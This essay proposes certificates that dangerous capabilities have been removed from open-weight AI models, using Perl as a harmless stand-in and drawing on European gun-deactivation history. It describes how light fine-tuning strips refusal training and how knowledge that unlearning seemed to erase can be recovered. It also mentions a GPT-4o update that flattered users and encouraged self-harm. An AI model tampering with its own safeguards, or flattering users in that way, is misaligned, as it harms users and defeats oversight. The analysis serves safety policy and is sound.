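# Certifying the Removal of Dangerous Capabilities Before Open-Weight Release: Lessons from Deactivated Firearms

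## What would a certificate of capability removal say?

A certificate of capability removal would be a formal assurance that an AI model cannot perform a named dangerous task, and will remain unable to after others download and alter it. These tasks are mostly helping with chemical or biological weapons and with cyberattacks. The certificate would have to be issued before the developer publishes the model, because nobody can take a published model back. Governments already do something similar with guns. A deactivated firearm is a once-working weapon that a gunsmith has altered to stop it from ever firing again, and in the European Union it comes with an official certificate.

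### Weights and open release

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights hold whatever the model has learned. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the weights are computer files, so copying them costs almost nothing.

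Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models open source, which is usually wrong because most of their developers withhold the training data and training code. For misuse, the weights matter most. A licence can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

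Publishing weights lets researchers study the model directly, small organisations adapt it to a neglected language or a specialised job, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. Open models are close behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, that the gap in cyber capabilities is four to seven months. A dangerous skill that first appears in a closed model may therefore be downloadable within a year.

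A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who already has a copy keeps it and can post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make users install a corrected version.

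People who download a model also change it, most commonly by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal drafting or medical notes. Tampering means any change a downloader makes to the weights or to the model's internal activity while it runs. It includes fine-tuning, cutting parts out of the network, and merging two models. Some people weaken safeguards this way without intending to. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which ordinary fine-tuning by well-meaning users eroded a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often missed it. A downloader can also switch off any external filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, so a certificate for an open-weight model has to concern the weights alone.

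### Declining, forgetting and never having learned

Suppose a developer wanted to publish a model that still writes good Python but cannot program in Perl, an older language used mainly for processing text. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used Perl as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, to measure removal without handling hazardous material. The developer could produce such a model in three ways.

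The easiest method is refusal training. The developer trains the model on many requests for Perl, each followed by a polite refusal, until it declines such requests. The ability to write Perl stays in the weights, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

Unlearning goes further. The developer edits the trained model's weights until the Perl programs it writes stop working, while checking that its Python and ordinary prose survive. It is hard to tell from the outside whether the edit has erased the knowledge or only blocked the usual route to it. In a parallel test on geography, Proud and Fram edited models so heavily that the models ranked the right completion first only 47 to 60 percent of the time. When asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate answer, the same models still picked the right one for every fact, even though the edits had already done more collateral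 damage (loss of harmless abilities) than the experiment allowed. The knowledge had survived in a form that the first test didn't reach. The Perl removal was no more secure, since eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance in the cleanest runs.

The third way is data filtering, in which the developer leaves Perl manuals and Perl code out of the training data so that the model never learns the language. If the filter caught everything, there is nothing to uncover, but a downloader can still teach the model Perl. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes removing a capability that a model already has from making the model resist acquiring one later. A downloader may not even need to train the model. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that had never learned about biological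 threats answered questions on them well when given a text containing the answers. With Perl, the equivalent is pasting in the manual. How much a model can work out from permitted material is also unsettled. A model trained on a lot of code in related languages could presumably work out some Perl.

For a certificate, capability removal covers the second and third ways but not refusal training. All three models look alike to a certifier in ordinary use, because none of them returns a working Perl script when asked for one. They differ in how they behave after someone modifies the weights, and prompting the models without modifying them will not reveal that difference.

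### Six things a standard has to settle

Any standard for such a certificate has to specify what the certificate claims, what test supports the claim, what result counts as a pass, who certifies, what happens after a failure, and how long the certificate lasts.

The claim cannot be that the capability is gone for good. As Proud and Fram point out, an attacker with enough computing power could train a model from scratch, so no change to the weights makes the return of a capability impossible. A truthful claim therefore comes with an attack budget, a limit on the data, computation, time, money and skill that it assumes the attacker will spend. They write the goal as a pair of conditions on the edited weights θ, given here in slightly simplified form:

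$$\Delta U_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f(a(\theta)) \le \tau$$

The first condition limits collateral damage by requiring that the loss of other abilities, ΔU, not exceed ε. The second requires that the model's highest score on the removed skill, *M*, across every attack *a* within the budget *B* and every question format *f*, not exceed τ. In the Perl case, a certificate might state, with invented figures, that the model solves at most one Perl problem in ten after any fine-tuning on up to 500 examples. Proud and Fram set actual limits for the first condition, including that pass rates in Python and in Bash, another programming language, should each fall by less than ten percentage points.

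A certificate could instead state how much effort an attack requires. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a lower limit on the number of training updates an attacker needs before the model's error on the target task falls below a set threshold. The limit must hold for every attack in a named family and every model in a named class. If the family contains only one attack, the paper calls the certificate attack-relative, and the limit may not hold for other attacks. The definition counts only updates, so a certificate about cost would have to add the price of any preparation. Policymakers would probably find this second form easier to use, because they could compare the required effort with the resources of a particular kind of attacker. However, updates are a poor unit for that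 comparison when thousands of them may cost only tens of dollars.

Both forms use an attack as the test. In a tamper test, skilled people modify the weights and measure how much of the removed capability returns, which is what "recovery" means for models. The maximum in the formula is hard to establish because nobody can try every attack. The test samples a few, but the certificate has to cover all of them. Casper and colleagues report that safeguards that hold against some kinds of tampering fail against others, and that the field has no standard procedure for such tests.

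A certifier could set the pass threshold τ at a fixed level of skill or base it on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. Using marginal risk seems reasonable for a single release, since there is little point in withholding what everyone already has. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over a series of releases, even if each is acceptable compared with the last. A fixed level avoids this accumulation but may forbid capabilities that are already freely available.

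The certifier could be the developer, a private auditor or a public body, but it needs the model's weights before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks audits with full access to the model and the selection of training data as the two most important techniques available, but adds that no current method offers a hard guarantee. A developer has the access and expertise to certify its own model, but it has a conflict of interest because it wants to release the model.

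If a model fails before release, the developer can withhold it or try again. It is harder to respond when a model passes and someone restores the removed capability a month later. Withdrawing the certificate would not retrieve copies already downloaded, but it could oblige hosting sites to take the model down, or count against the developer's next application, if the standard provided for that in advance. Bengio and colleagues also call it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

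A certificate's claim about what an attacker can do for a given sum may be true in January and false by summer, even if the weights haven't changed, because attacks improve and computing gets cheaper. A standard could therefore give certificates an expiry date or require fresh tests. Expiry would warn hosts and users and provide evidence for the next decision, but it wouldn't stop copies already in circulation from running.

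### Why deactivated firearms, and where the comparison stops

The owner of a working gun may want to sell it to a collector, a museum or a film company, so a gunsmith alters the parts that make it fire. A verifying entity, the body that checks the work against a technical standard, then marks the gun and issues the certificate. The gun can now pass to buyers who would have found it harder to acquire a live one, because the authorities rely mainly on the alteration rather than on vetting the buyer. A model released with open weights after capability removal would likewise be altered, checked and handed to strangers, who could work on undoing the alteration in private for as long as they liked. Some deactivated guns did return to use, and governments tightened their standards in response, so there is a record of how certificates of this kind fail.

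The comparison with firearms is weakest on copying. Someone who reactivates a gun has one working gun and must repeat the work for the next. Police can seize it, and a mark on the metal ties it to its paperwork. Weights have no such limits. The first person to recover a capability can post the recovered copy, and then nobody else needs the skill. A firearms standard may be adequate even if a few expert gunsmiths can defeat it, but a standard for weights has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share, which is much harder.

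Models are also harder to inspect. A trained examiner can look at a gun and see whether someone has made the required alterations, but nobody can look at a model's weights and pick out the part that encodes Perl. Capability also comes in degrees, so a model that solves a tenth of the problems can't be classed as simply working or deactivated, as a gun can. Models are easier to test in one respect. An examiner who tried hard to reactivate a gun could ruin it, while a tester can attack a thousand exact copies of a model and leave the original unchanged.

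### No standard yet

As of early December 2026, no standard for certifying capability removal appears to be in force, though this is hard to confirm for every jurisdiction. The clearest evidence comes from a survey on the broader question of open release, dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. Özcan and colleagues reviewed the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they discuss, is voluntary and advises developers to take core safety measures before release.

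Later developments have not obviously filled the gap. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for reviewing advanced models, but the review is voluntary. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering open-weight models from US companies. The framework's text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

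The nearest thing to a release standard is a policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published in December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy requires documented evidence of a safety margin before the company opens the weights of its most capable models. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the approval comes from DeepSeek's own ethics committee, which draws its members from the company's teams and may invite outside experts when necessary.

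## How did deactivated guns return to use?

DeepSeek relies on its own committee, but in 1988 Britain gave outside bodies the job of checking deactivated guns. Some of those guns still came back into use. Elsewhere in Europe, criminals often did not need to reactivate a certified gun, because shops legally sold altered guns that nobody had certified as permanently disabled. Only the British case tests how well certificates work, but the two are easy to confuse because journalists and officials have called both kinds of gun "deactivated".

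### American trophies and German police pistols

American servicemen brought captured machine guns home from the Second World War. Federal law had taxed machine guns and required their registration since 1934, but the Treasury, which enforced the law, did not require owners to register a trophy once a prescribed alteration had left it unable to fire. Collectors call these guns DEWATs, short for "deactivated war trophies".

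The Gun Control Act of 1968 ended the exemption. It widened the legal definition of a machine gun to include weapons that could readily be restored to automatic fire, and also the frame or receiver alone, the part that houses the firing mechanism. An unaltered deactivated trophy with its original receiver therefore became a machine gun again in law. Owners had an amnesty of about a month, from 2 November 1968, to register their trophies, and could not register them afterwards. The legal definition now covered what someone could turn a gun into as well as whether it fired, and a tamper test likewise checks what someone could turn a model into.

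In the early 1970s, deactivated surplus police pistols went on sale to civilians in West Germany. *From Legal to Lethal* (Florquin and King, 2018), a study of how altered guns reach criminals in Europe, reports that police were seizing reactivated ones by 1972. The sales eventually stopped because of the seizures. The deactivation specification was presumably at fault, since these were official weapons that the state had released as harmless.

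### Britain's mark and certificate

Britain's scheme rests on section 8 of the *Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988*. Under this section, a court must presume that a gun can no longer fire, and is therefore no longer legally a firearm, if two conditions are met. First, the gun must carry an approved mark from one of the two proof houses, in London and Birmingham, which normally test gun barrels for safety, or from another approved body. Second, the body that marked the gun must have certified in writing that the gun has undergone work of a kind approved by the Secretary of State.

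The presumption holds "unless the contrary is shown", so a mark does not protect the owner of a gun that turns out to fire. The certificate describes the work done to the gun, but not how much skill or time someone would need to undo it. Section 8 gives the certificate no expiry date. The technical requirements are in a separate specification, which ministers can revise without a new Act.

Section 8 also did not make the mark compulsory. It gave owners an easy way to prove that a gun was no longer a firearm, but they could still prove it in other ways. Florquin and King cite a 2010 parliamentary report that Britain had 300,000 deactivated guns, of which roughly 200,000 had gone to the proof authorities. If those figures are right, the authorities had never checked about a third of the guns that people treated as deactivated.

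The government tightened the specification in 1995 and again in 2010, but neither revision cancelled the certificates already issued. A gun that a proof house had passed in 1990 kept its mark and its legal status, even if the same work would have failed a few years later. By 2010 the National Ballistics Intelligence Service, which analyses guns and ammunition recovered by British police, had found that criminals were using some guns that had been deactivated to the pre-1995 standard and then reactivated. *Triggering Terror* (Duquet, 2018), a collection of studies on illicit gun markets, describes a further profile from 2012, which found that reactivated guns were used in comparatively few shootings, but that those shootings tended to be murders or acts of intimidation.

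A few people could return many guns to use. In 2009 police found a workshop in Liverpool where two men had reactivated at least 45 firearms, including submachine guns. Police linked four of the recovered weapons to nine shootings, one of them a murder. In January 2016 a court convicted a former soldier of reactivating more than 40 guns in London. Police had recovered only eight of them by then. The published accounts of the two cases do not say which specification the guns had met, so they are good evidence that deactivated guns returned to use, but not that the specification then in force had failed.

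Parliament dealt with the older guns in 2017 by adding section 8A to the *Firearms (Amendment) Act 1988*. The section makes it an offence to sell or give away a "defectively deactivated" weapon, meaning one that cannot fire but does not meet the specification in force on the day of the sale. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Keeping such a gun is not an offence under the section, and licensed museums may still pass older pieces to one another. According to the government guidance *Deactivated firearms* (2016), an older gun can still receive a certificate valid only in the United Kingdom, but the owner must have it brought up to the current specification before selling or exporting it.

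For more than two decades after the first revision, guns altered under the weaker rules could change hands freely, and since then the law has applied to each one only when it is sold. That remedy depends on being able to send the gun back for more work, which is not possible with downloaded weights. A similar rule could still apply to the sites that host a model, since their role is roughly that of the seller.

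Stricter deactivation rules can also make guns deactivated under older rules more attractive. The European rules of 2015 and 2018 made deactivated guns impossible to take apart, which collectors disliked. Jongleux and Florquin (2020) report in *Monitoring the Response to Converted Firearms in Europe* that a black market developed for guns deactivated to earlier standards. The experts they interviewed did not consider those guns a significant source of trafficking at the time.

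### What Europe left to its members

The European Community's 1991 firearms directive set minimum rules on who could buy and own guns. It excluded deactivated firearms and alarm weapons from its definition of a firearm but set no technical standard for deactivation. Each country therefore decided how thoroughly a gun had to be disabled before the directive stopped applying to it.

A European Commission report in 2000 recorded that most member states wanted a common technical standard because of the threat of reactivation, but no standard followed. An amendment in 2008 required that deactivated guns carry a mark and that all their essential parts be permanently inoperable, but it did not specify how to disable them. In February 2015, *From Replica to Real*, a briefing from the Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, noted that national requirements still varied in rigour and that knowledgeable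 people could in many cases overcome them.

Open borders let a buyer choose the country whose deactivation rules suited him. A retired man in Marseille bought 132 deactivated handguns over several years from a shop in Barcelona, drove them home a few at a time, reactivated them and sold them to people with criminal connections. Several of the guns later featured in murder cases, and in 2014 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Spain's deactivation standard was evidently weak, and because standards differed between countries, criminals in France could exploit it.

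A reputation for strict standards did not guarantee safety either. In April 2013 a 19-year-old shot three people dead in Istres, in southern France, with a rifle deactivated in Germany, whose standards were supposed to be high. He had bought it from a German website for €267. Florquin and King class him as self-trained. They report that he failed to reactivate two similar rifles from a French website before he succeeded with this one, using instructions he found online. The specification probably stopped many casual attempts, but it did not stop an amateur who could afford to fail twice first.

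In Austria the weak point was checking that guns had been deactivated. From 2008 criminals obtained pistols from a gun shop that sold them as deactivated, although the alterations, according to Duquet, were "either insufficient or even non-existent". Police sources said the shop had bought as many as 2,900 guns, including about 300 automatic weapons. A Swedish student was killed with a reactivated pistol of this kind outside Paris in April 2008. A better specification does not help if nobody verifies that the work was done. Investigators have also found that criminals put false deactivation marks on guns that had never been deactivated.

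These cases are serious, but they do not show that most deactivated guns returned to use. France's national proof house deactivated 3,046 guns in 2016 alone, while French authorities were seizing 60 to 80 reactivated guns a year. Police do not find every reactivated gun, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. Even so, reactivated guns appear to have been a small part of the illegal supply, and other kinds of altered guns were causing more trouble.

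### Four kinds of altered gun

Four products that looked much alike on a shop wall had different histories and different legal treatment.

| Type | What it is | What it can fire when sold | Rules before the changes of 2015 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivated firearm | A real gun with its essential parts disabled | Nothing | Outside the 1991 directive; national rules on the alteration |
| Acoustic expansion weapon | A real gun altered to fire only blanks | Blanks | In Slovakia, on sale to any adult with an identity document |
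| Alarm pistol | An imitation built from the start to fire blanks, usually in weaker metal | Blank, irritant or signal cartridges | Outside the 1991 directive; registration in some countries and none in others |
| Gun altered to a Flobert calibre | A real gun altered to fire very small projectiles, meant for target practice | 4 or 6 mm Flobert ammunition | Few restrictions in Slovakia and some other countries |

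Acoustic expansion weapons were made for film-makers and battle re-enactors, who want guns that bang and flash, which deactivated guns cannot do. They need a working mechanism to fire blanks, and because they began as military weapons, they are strong enough for live ammunition. Florquin and King judge them significantly easier to restore than properly deactivated guns. French investigators thought a moderately experienced gunsmith would need about two hours, according to The Black Sea's *Route of weapons used in Paris terror attacks leads to Slovak online* (2016), part of a joint investigation by several European news organisations.

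The AI model most like an acoustic expansion weapon is one that has had only refusal training, because it still has the ability to produce the blocked output.

Alarm pistols were the most common of the four in many police records. Portuguese police seized 138 converted ones in 1999 and another 3,039 over the following ten years. The laboratory of the French gendarmerie, a military police force, examined 930 firearms between November 2015 and October 2016. Of these, 72 were converted alarm guns and 12 were converted acoustic expansion weapons. The French figures are only a rough guide, because the country's laboratories were examining fewer than half of the guns that police seized.

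Banning individual models did little. When Lithuania banned imports of one popular Russian alarm pistol in January 2007, traffickers switched to Italian ones. The trade declined only after Lithuania required owners to register all alarm guns in 2011. Turkey set manufacturing rules for alarm guns in 2008 but exempted those made for export, so the easily converted versions went to Europe, and smugglers brought some back into Turkey.

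Specialists still treat deactivated, acoustic expansion and Flobert weapons as separate classes, as in a Small Arms Survey working paper (2024). Police and journalists, however, often use "reactivating" for all three, which suggests that someone had first deactivated the gun. "Conversion" is the accurate word for acoustic expansion weapons, because they could already fire blanks when shops sold them.

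### Which rule failed in Paris?

On 8 January 2015 Amedy Coulibaly killed a police officer in Montrouge, just outside Paris. The next day he took hostages at the Hypercacher, a Jewish supermarket, and killed four people. Many later accounts describe his weapons as deactivated guns. If those accounts were right, the attacks would be the strongest evidence against certified deactivation.

The French Interior Ministry's list of the weapons, reproduced in a chapter of Duquet, includes two Czechoslovak vz. 58 rifles and six Tokarev pistols. All eight were converted acoustic expansion weapons from Slovakia. Investigators traced both rifles and three of the pistols to one Slovak gun shop, and the other three pistols to the company that had altered them. The ninth gun on the list, an old revolver, did not carry that company's mark, and nobody managed to trace it.

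The same list shows how the confusion arose. It classes the last three pistols as acoustic expansion weapons but also describes them as "deactivated" by the Slovak company. The Black Sea agrees with the list on the facts and uses the word just as loosely, writing that the company had "de-activated" a rifle "into a blank-firing weapon".

The supply route was short and mostly legal. The two rifles dated from 1961 and 1964. The company altered them in 2013 and 2014, and the shop sold them in 2014 for a few hundred euros each. One went to a shopkeeper from near Lille, who was also an informant for the gendarmerie, and the other to a Belgian customer. Both buyers were buying such guns in quantity. Someone converted the rifles before Coulibaly obtained them, but how they reached him remained unclear, and the suspected suppliers denied selling to him directly. German federal police believed that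 the shop had sold 14,000 such weapons abroad.

Slovakia at the time had no national standard to ensure that this kind of alteration was irreversible, and the shop could sell to anyone over 18 who showed an identity document. The failure lay in the rule that put a converted-looking toy and a barely altered army rifle in the same lightly regulated category, not in certification, since no proof house had certified that the guns would never fire again. Florquin and King treat acoustic expansion weapons as a branch of deactivation because both begin with a real gun, but they also stress that a deactivated gun should not be able to fire even a blank. Differences between countries' rules spread the problem across Europe, since a buyer in a strict country could order from Slovakia by post.

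Reports also conflict about the guns used in the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* two days before the supermarket siege. The Slovak Spectator reported a researcher's statement that arms from Slovakia were used there, in an article that describes such arms as deactivated. The Interior Ministry lists Serbian-made rifles and pistols for the two attackers, Saïd and Chérif Kouachi, and does not record any of them as having been deactivated. The Black Sea describes the rifles as live weapons from the Balkans. The statement appears to result from confusing the brothers' attack with that of their associate Coulibaly.

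The terrorist Mohamed Merah killed seven people in Toulouse and Montauban, France, in March 2012. One of the seven firearms later associated with him was a pistol that had actually been deactivated, in Spain, and then reactivated. This pistol drew far less attention than the Paris weapons, although it is better evidence of a weak deactivation specification. The European Union first responded to the Paris attacks in December 2015 with a common standard for deactivated guns, and did not address acoustic expansion weapons until 2017.

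### The guns that reached Britain

The same Slovak trade supplied the guns in what the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, believed to be the largest seizure of automatic weapons on the British mainland. The agency's *Gun Runners* recounts that a motor cruiser from Boulogne brought them up the River Medway in Kent on 10 August 2015. The agency's statement, reproduced in WiredGov's *We now officially gangsters*, lists 22 vz. 58 assault rifles, nine Skorpion machine pistols, 58 magazines and more than a thousand rounds of ammunition.

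The guns were acoustic expansion weapons when they left a Slovak shop. According to a British official who corresponded with Florquin and King, they were converted in Poland before going on to France. Each had cost between £120 and £320 and could have sold for up to £4,000 in Britain. Members of the gang received sentences of five years and four months to 30 years.

Britain's proof houses never saw these guns, and its deactivation specification did not apply to them. The failure was again in the Slovak category, and Britain's strict law made evasion more profitable. Guns had already been arriving by post on a smaller scale. In spring 2014 a prisoner in London used a smartphone to order eight converted Skorpions from a seller in Germany, who posted them to addresses in the city. Investigators identified the seller as a student in Bavaria who had been buying guns from the same Slovak shop that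 supplied the Paris weapons and converting them in his basement.

In July 2015, Slovakia tightened its law to require that acoustic expansion weapons be registered with the police and to ban online sales to the public. But checks on buyers were still weak. In early 2016, a reporter working with The Black Sea obtained wholesale customer status using documents copied from the internet. Meanwhile, the companies that had made acoustic expansion weapons shifted towards guns altered to Flobert calibres, which the new rules did not cover in the same way. Police in several countries feared that criminals would restore these guns too.

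Florquin and King argue that a more general rule, keeping every altered gun in the legal category of the original weapon, would have prevented this substitution. No one would then gain anything by inventing a new kind of alteration. The American law of 1968 had a similar effect for machine guns. But under such a rule, honest collectors lose the benefit of even a very thorough alteration, and the state has little use for a certificate. The equivalent for AI would be to treat every modified version of a dangerous model as dangerous until someone has shown otherwise, instead of giving separate, lighter treatment to each new technique for making models safer.

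### Munich and the Spanish warehouse

The July 2016 shooting at a Munich shopping centre, which killed nine people, is harder to classify. Florquin and King write that the gunman "reportedly" used a reactivated Glock pistol bought on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. In The Slovak Spectator, the same researcher links the attack to weapons from Slovakia, but the mistake about *Charlie Hebdo* makes this claim weak evidence.

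Slovak police had recorded Glocks among the acoustic expansion weapons on the market. If the Munich pistol was one of them, the failure was the same as in Paris. If a state had certified it as deactivated, either the specification was too weak or the checking was poor. The word "reactivated" doesn't show which kind of gun it was, because people also used the word loosely for the Paris guns. Munich should therefore not count as a proven failure of a deactivation standard, though many lists of such failures include it.

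On 12 and 13 January 2017, Spanish police, supported by the EU police agency Europol, seized more than 10,000 easily restored deactivated rifles, along with anti-aircraft machine guns, grenades and parts for reactivating weapons. Operation Portu centred on a sports equipment shop that served as cover for the trade and sent guns by parcel to customers in Spain and abroad, including organised crime groups and drug traffickers. Investigators had found no link to terrorism when Florquin and King published their account in 2018.

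These were real deactivated firearms, many of them former Spanish army rifles, and the traders had acquired them legally before Spain strengthened its specification in 2011. Spain had recognised six years earlier that the old specification had failed, but the new rules left the existing stock on the market, and a single dealer could hold thousands of guns altered under the old ones. Foreign customers could buy them too, so even countries that had always been strict were exposed to guns deactivated under Spain's weaker rules.

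The West German pistols, the Spanish rifles and the Slovak weapons all started as government surplus. States have often deactivated such weapons and sold them to raise money. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe recommends destroying surplus weapons instead, and its 2018 deactivation standards explicitly allow states to require this.

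## What did the common European standard change?

Since 8 April 2016, anyone who deactivates a gun in the European Union has had to follow a single specification. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2403* (2015) introduced it after the Paris attacks. The EU's firearms directive already required countries to have an official body verify deactivations, but gave those bodies no common specification. The regulation probably made newly deactivated guns harder to reactivate, although there seems to be no reliable count from before and after. A 2017 directive, which many countries were late to adopt, introduced the rules on guns altered to fire blanks.

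The delay was possible because each country must first write a directive into national law. The deactivation specification was in an EU regulation, which binds people directly, so it took effect everywhere on the same day.

### Who alters the gun and who checks it

Each country decides by law who may deactivate guns, which can include public bodies, companies or individual gunsmiths. It also designates an entity to verify the work. One organisation may do both if different people within it do each task. The directive had let countries confirm a successful check with a certificate, a written record or a mark on the gun. The regulation requires both a certificate and a mark.

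If a gun passes, the verifying entity puts a common mark on it. The mark consists of a deactivation symbol, a country code, the verifying entity's symbol and the year. The frame carries all four parts, while the other essential components carry only the first two. The mark must be visible and impossible to remove, and the gun must keep its original serial number.

The verifying entity then gives the owner a certificate, in English and the national language, confirming that the work followed the specification. The owner must keep it and pass it on with the gun in any sale. The country keeps a record of the certificate number and the deactivation date for at least 20 years. The regulation sets no expiry date.

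Other member states must recognise the certificate, but the common specification is a minimum. A country may add its own deactivation measures and then ask for proof that an incoming gun meets them too.

Countries chose different kinds of bodies as verifying entities. The list on the European Commission's *Firearms Directive* page, dated September 2025, includes proof houses in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain, and police forensic laboratories in Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. Slovakia uses a military testing institute, Greece uses an army maintenance depot and a naval weapons directorate, and Czechia lists its police headquarters and 14 regional police directorates. The quality of inspection presumably varies, because a proof house examines guns every day while a regional police office may rarely see a deactivated one.

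The list is not entirely clear. For Austria, it names the Interior Ministry and more than 40 private gunsmiths and manufacturers, including Glock, who may be authorised to deactivate guns but not to verify deactivations. It still includes the two British proof houses, almost five years after Britain left the single market.

### How the specification works

The technical requirements are in an annex, which had three tables in its 2015 version. The first listed eight types of firearm, from pistols to muzzle-loaders. The second described 31 numbered operations under ten headings, mostly for components such as the barrel or the magazine. The third was a grid that showed which operations each type required. To deactivate a revolver, a gunsmith found the revolver column in the grid and looked up each marked operation in the second table.

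The standard required work on several components for most types of firearm, so restoring one of them would not make the gun fire. It required far more operations for automatic weapons than for muzzle-loaders. Many of its entries gave a minimum size or proportion that an examiner could measure.

An examiner can therefore approve a gun without trying to reactivate it. But the certificate confirms only that someone carried out the listed operations. The Commission, with technical advice from the international commission that oversees proof houses, decided in advance whether those operations were sufficient. If the European Commission misjudged one type of gun, every certificate for that type has the same flaw.

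For pistols with polymer frames, the annex also let national law place the final sealing step after the official check, presumably because inspectors cannot see the work inside a sealed gun.

The law defines a deactivated firearm as one whose essential components nobody can remove, replace or modify to allow reactivation "in any way". No list of workshop operations could guarantee that. When the Commission revised the specification in 2018, it stated the more modest aim of preventing reactivation with "ordinary tools".

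### The revision of 2018

In the first version of the standard, some entries required "appropriate measures" where the listed operation was impossible. This left the method to the gunsmith, so two countries could reasonably accept different work. The Commission had also not yet written the definitions it had promised. Historical re-enactors and suppliers of guns to film-makers complained that many older guns could not physically be reworked to the new specification, so their owners could not sell them.

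The European Commission set up a working group of national experts in September 2016. According to the recitals of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/337* (2018), the group wanted to remove ambiguities from the specification and make sure it worked for every type of firearm. Practitioners from the member states tested a draft for five weeks in February and March 2017. The Commission called this a stress test, but the main result it reported was a decision to change how the operations were presented. The practitioners were probably testing whether they could follow the instructions rather than whether someone else could undo the work.

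The revised specification has applied since 28 June 2018. It has a table of general principles and a separate set of operations for each type of firearm, so gunsmiths no longer work from a grid. It also covers exchange barrels (spare barrels made for a particular gun). The verifying entity must now be a public authority, whereas the 2015 text required only a "competent authority". The European Commission also made "EU" the deactivation mark in every country and called for certificates on paper that cannot be falsified.

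The 2015 annex called for a review at least every two years. The EU's legal database still lists the June 2018 text as current, so no later review has led to a change.

### Which altered guns the law still covers

Before 2017, deactivated guns fell outside European firearms law. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2017/853* (2017) ended this by putting them in category C, which covers firearms that owners must declare to the authorities. The stricter categories are B, which requires an authorisation, and A, which private owners generally may not have.

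Even a properly deactivated gun stays in the state's records, along with the date of its certified deactivation. Deactivated guns are in category C, which the distance-selling rules also cover, so a licensed dealer or a public authority must check an online buyer's identity by the time of delivery. Countries could suspend the duty to declare deactivated guns until March 2021 if the owner had acquired them before 14 September 2018.

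The directive treats acoustic expansion weapons, the real guns altered to fire only blanks, more strictly than deactivated guns and keeps them in the category of the original gun. A working automatic army rifle, like the vz. 58s used in Paris, belongs to category A and stays there if someone alters it to fire blanks. If a gunsmith deactivates it to the common specification, it moves to category C. Film companies can still use the blank-firing version, but they need the same permission as for a live automatic rifle.

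| Object | Treatment under the 2017 directive |
|---|---|
| Gun deactivated to the common specification | Category C: the owner must declare it |
| Real gun altered to fire only blanks | Same category as the original gun |
| Alarm gun that nobody can convert | Not a firearm |
| Alarm gun that someone could convert | A firearm |
| Gun altered to a Flobert calibre | A firearm, whatever its calibre or power |

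Guns converted to fire blanks stay in their original category, as Florquin and King recommended for all altered guns. This applies even to those that can never fire a projectile again, although the European Commission acknowledged in its 2021 review of the firearms directive, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, that some such guns exist and could be as safe as genuine alarm guns.

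### Guns deactivated under older rules

Someone who owned a deactivated gun before 8 April 2016 may keep it as it is unless it moves to another member state or goes on the market. A gunsmith must then bring it up to the common specification, and a verifying entity must check it. The regulation's recitals count gifts, exchanges and barter as going on the market.

This spared governments from calling in several hundred thousand privately owned guns, but it also left the older ones in place. The rule depends on owners obeying the law, because a thief or an illegal dealer will not send a gun back for more work. As one would expect from such a rule, Jongleux and Florquin found that a black market had developed for these older guns.

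The directive appears to apply the same condition to each new version of the specification. Its wording implies that a gun certified in 2017 under the first version would have to meet the revised version if its owner sold it after June 2018.

Countries with strict older standards could apply to avoid the rework. They had until 13 August 2017 to send the Commission the national standard they had used before April 2016 and explain why it was as secure as the common one. The Commission then had up to 12 months to decide. If it accepted the standard, guns deactivated under that standard would count as properly deactivated even when sold or moved abroad. Until then, owners who wanted to sell had to meet the common specification.

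Only the Netherlands and the United Kingdom appear to have applied. According to an undated European Commission page, the decisions were being prepared based on an assessment by national experts. It is unclear whether the Commission ever made them. The EU kept this option when it reissued the directive as a single text in 2021, but the deadline for applying had passed years earlier.

### Testing alarm guns by model

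Factories make many alarm guns to the same design, so authorities can test one gun of each design instead of every gun, just as a certifier could test one copy of an AI model. The 2017 directive requires countries to ensure that nobody can convert these guns to fire live ammunition. Guns of any design that fails count as firearms, and buyers must meet the same conditions as for other firearms.

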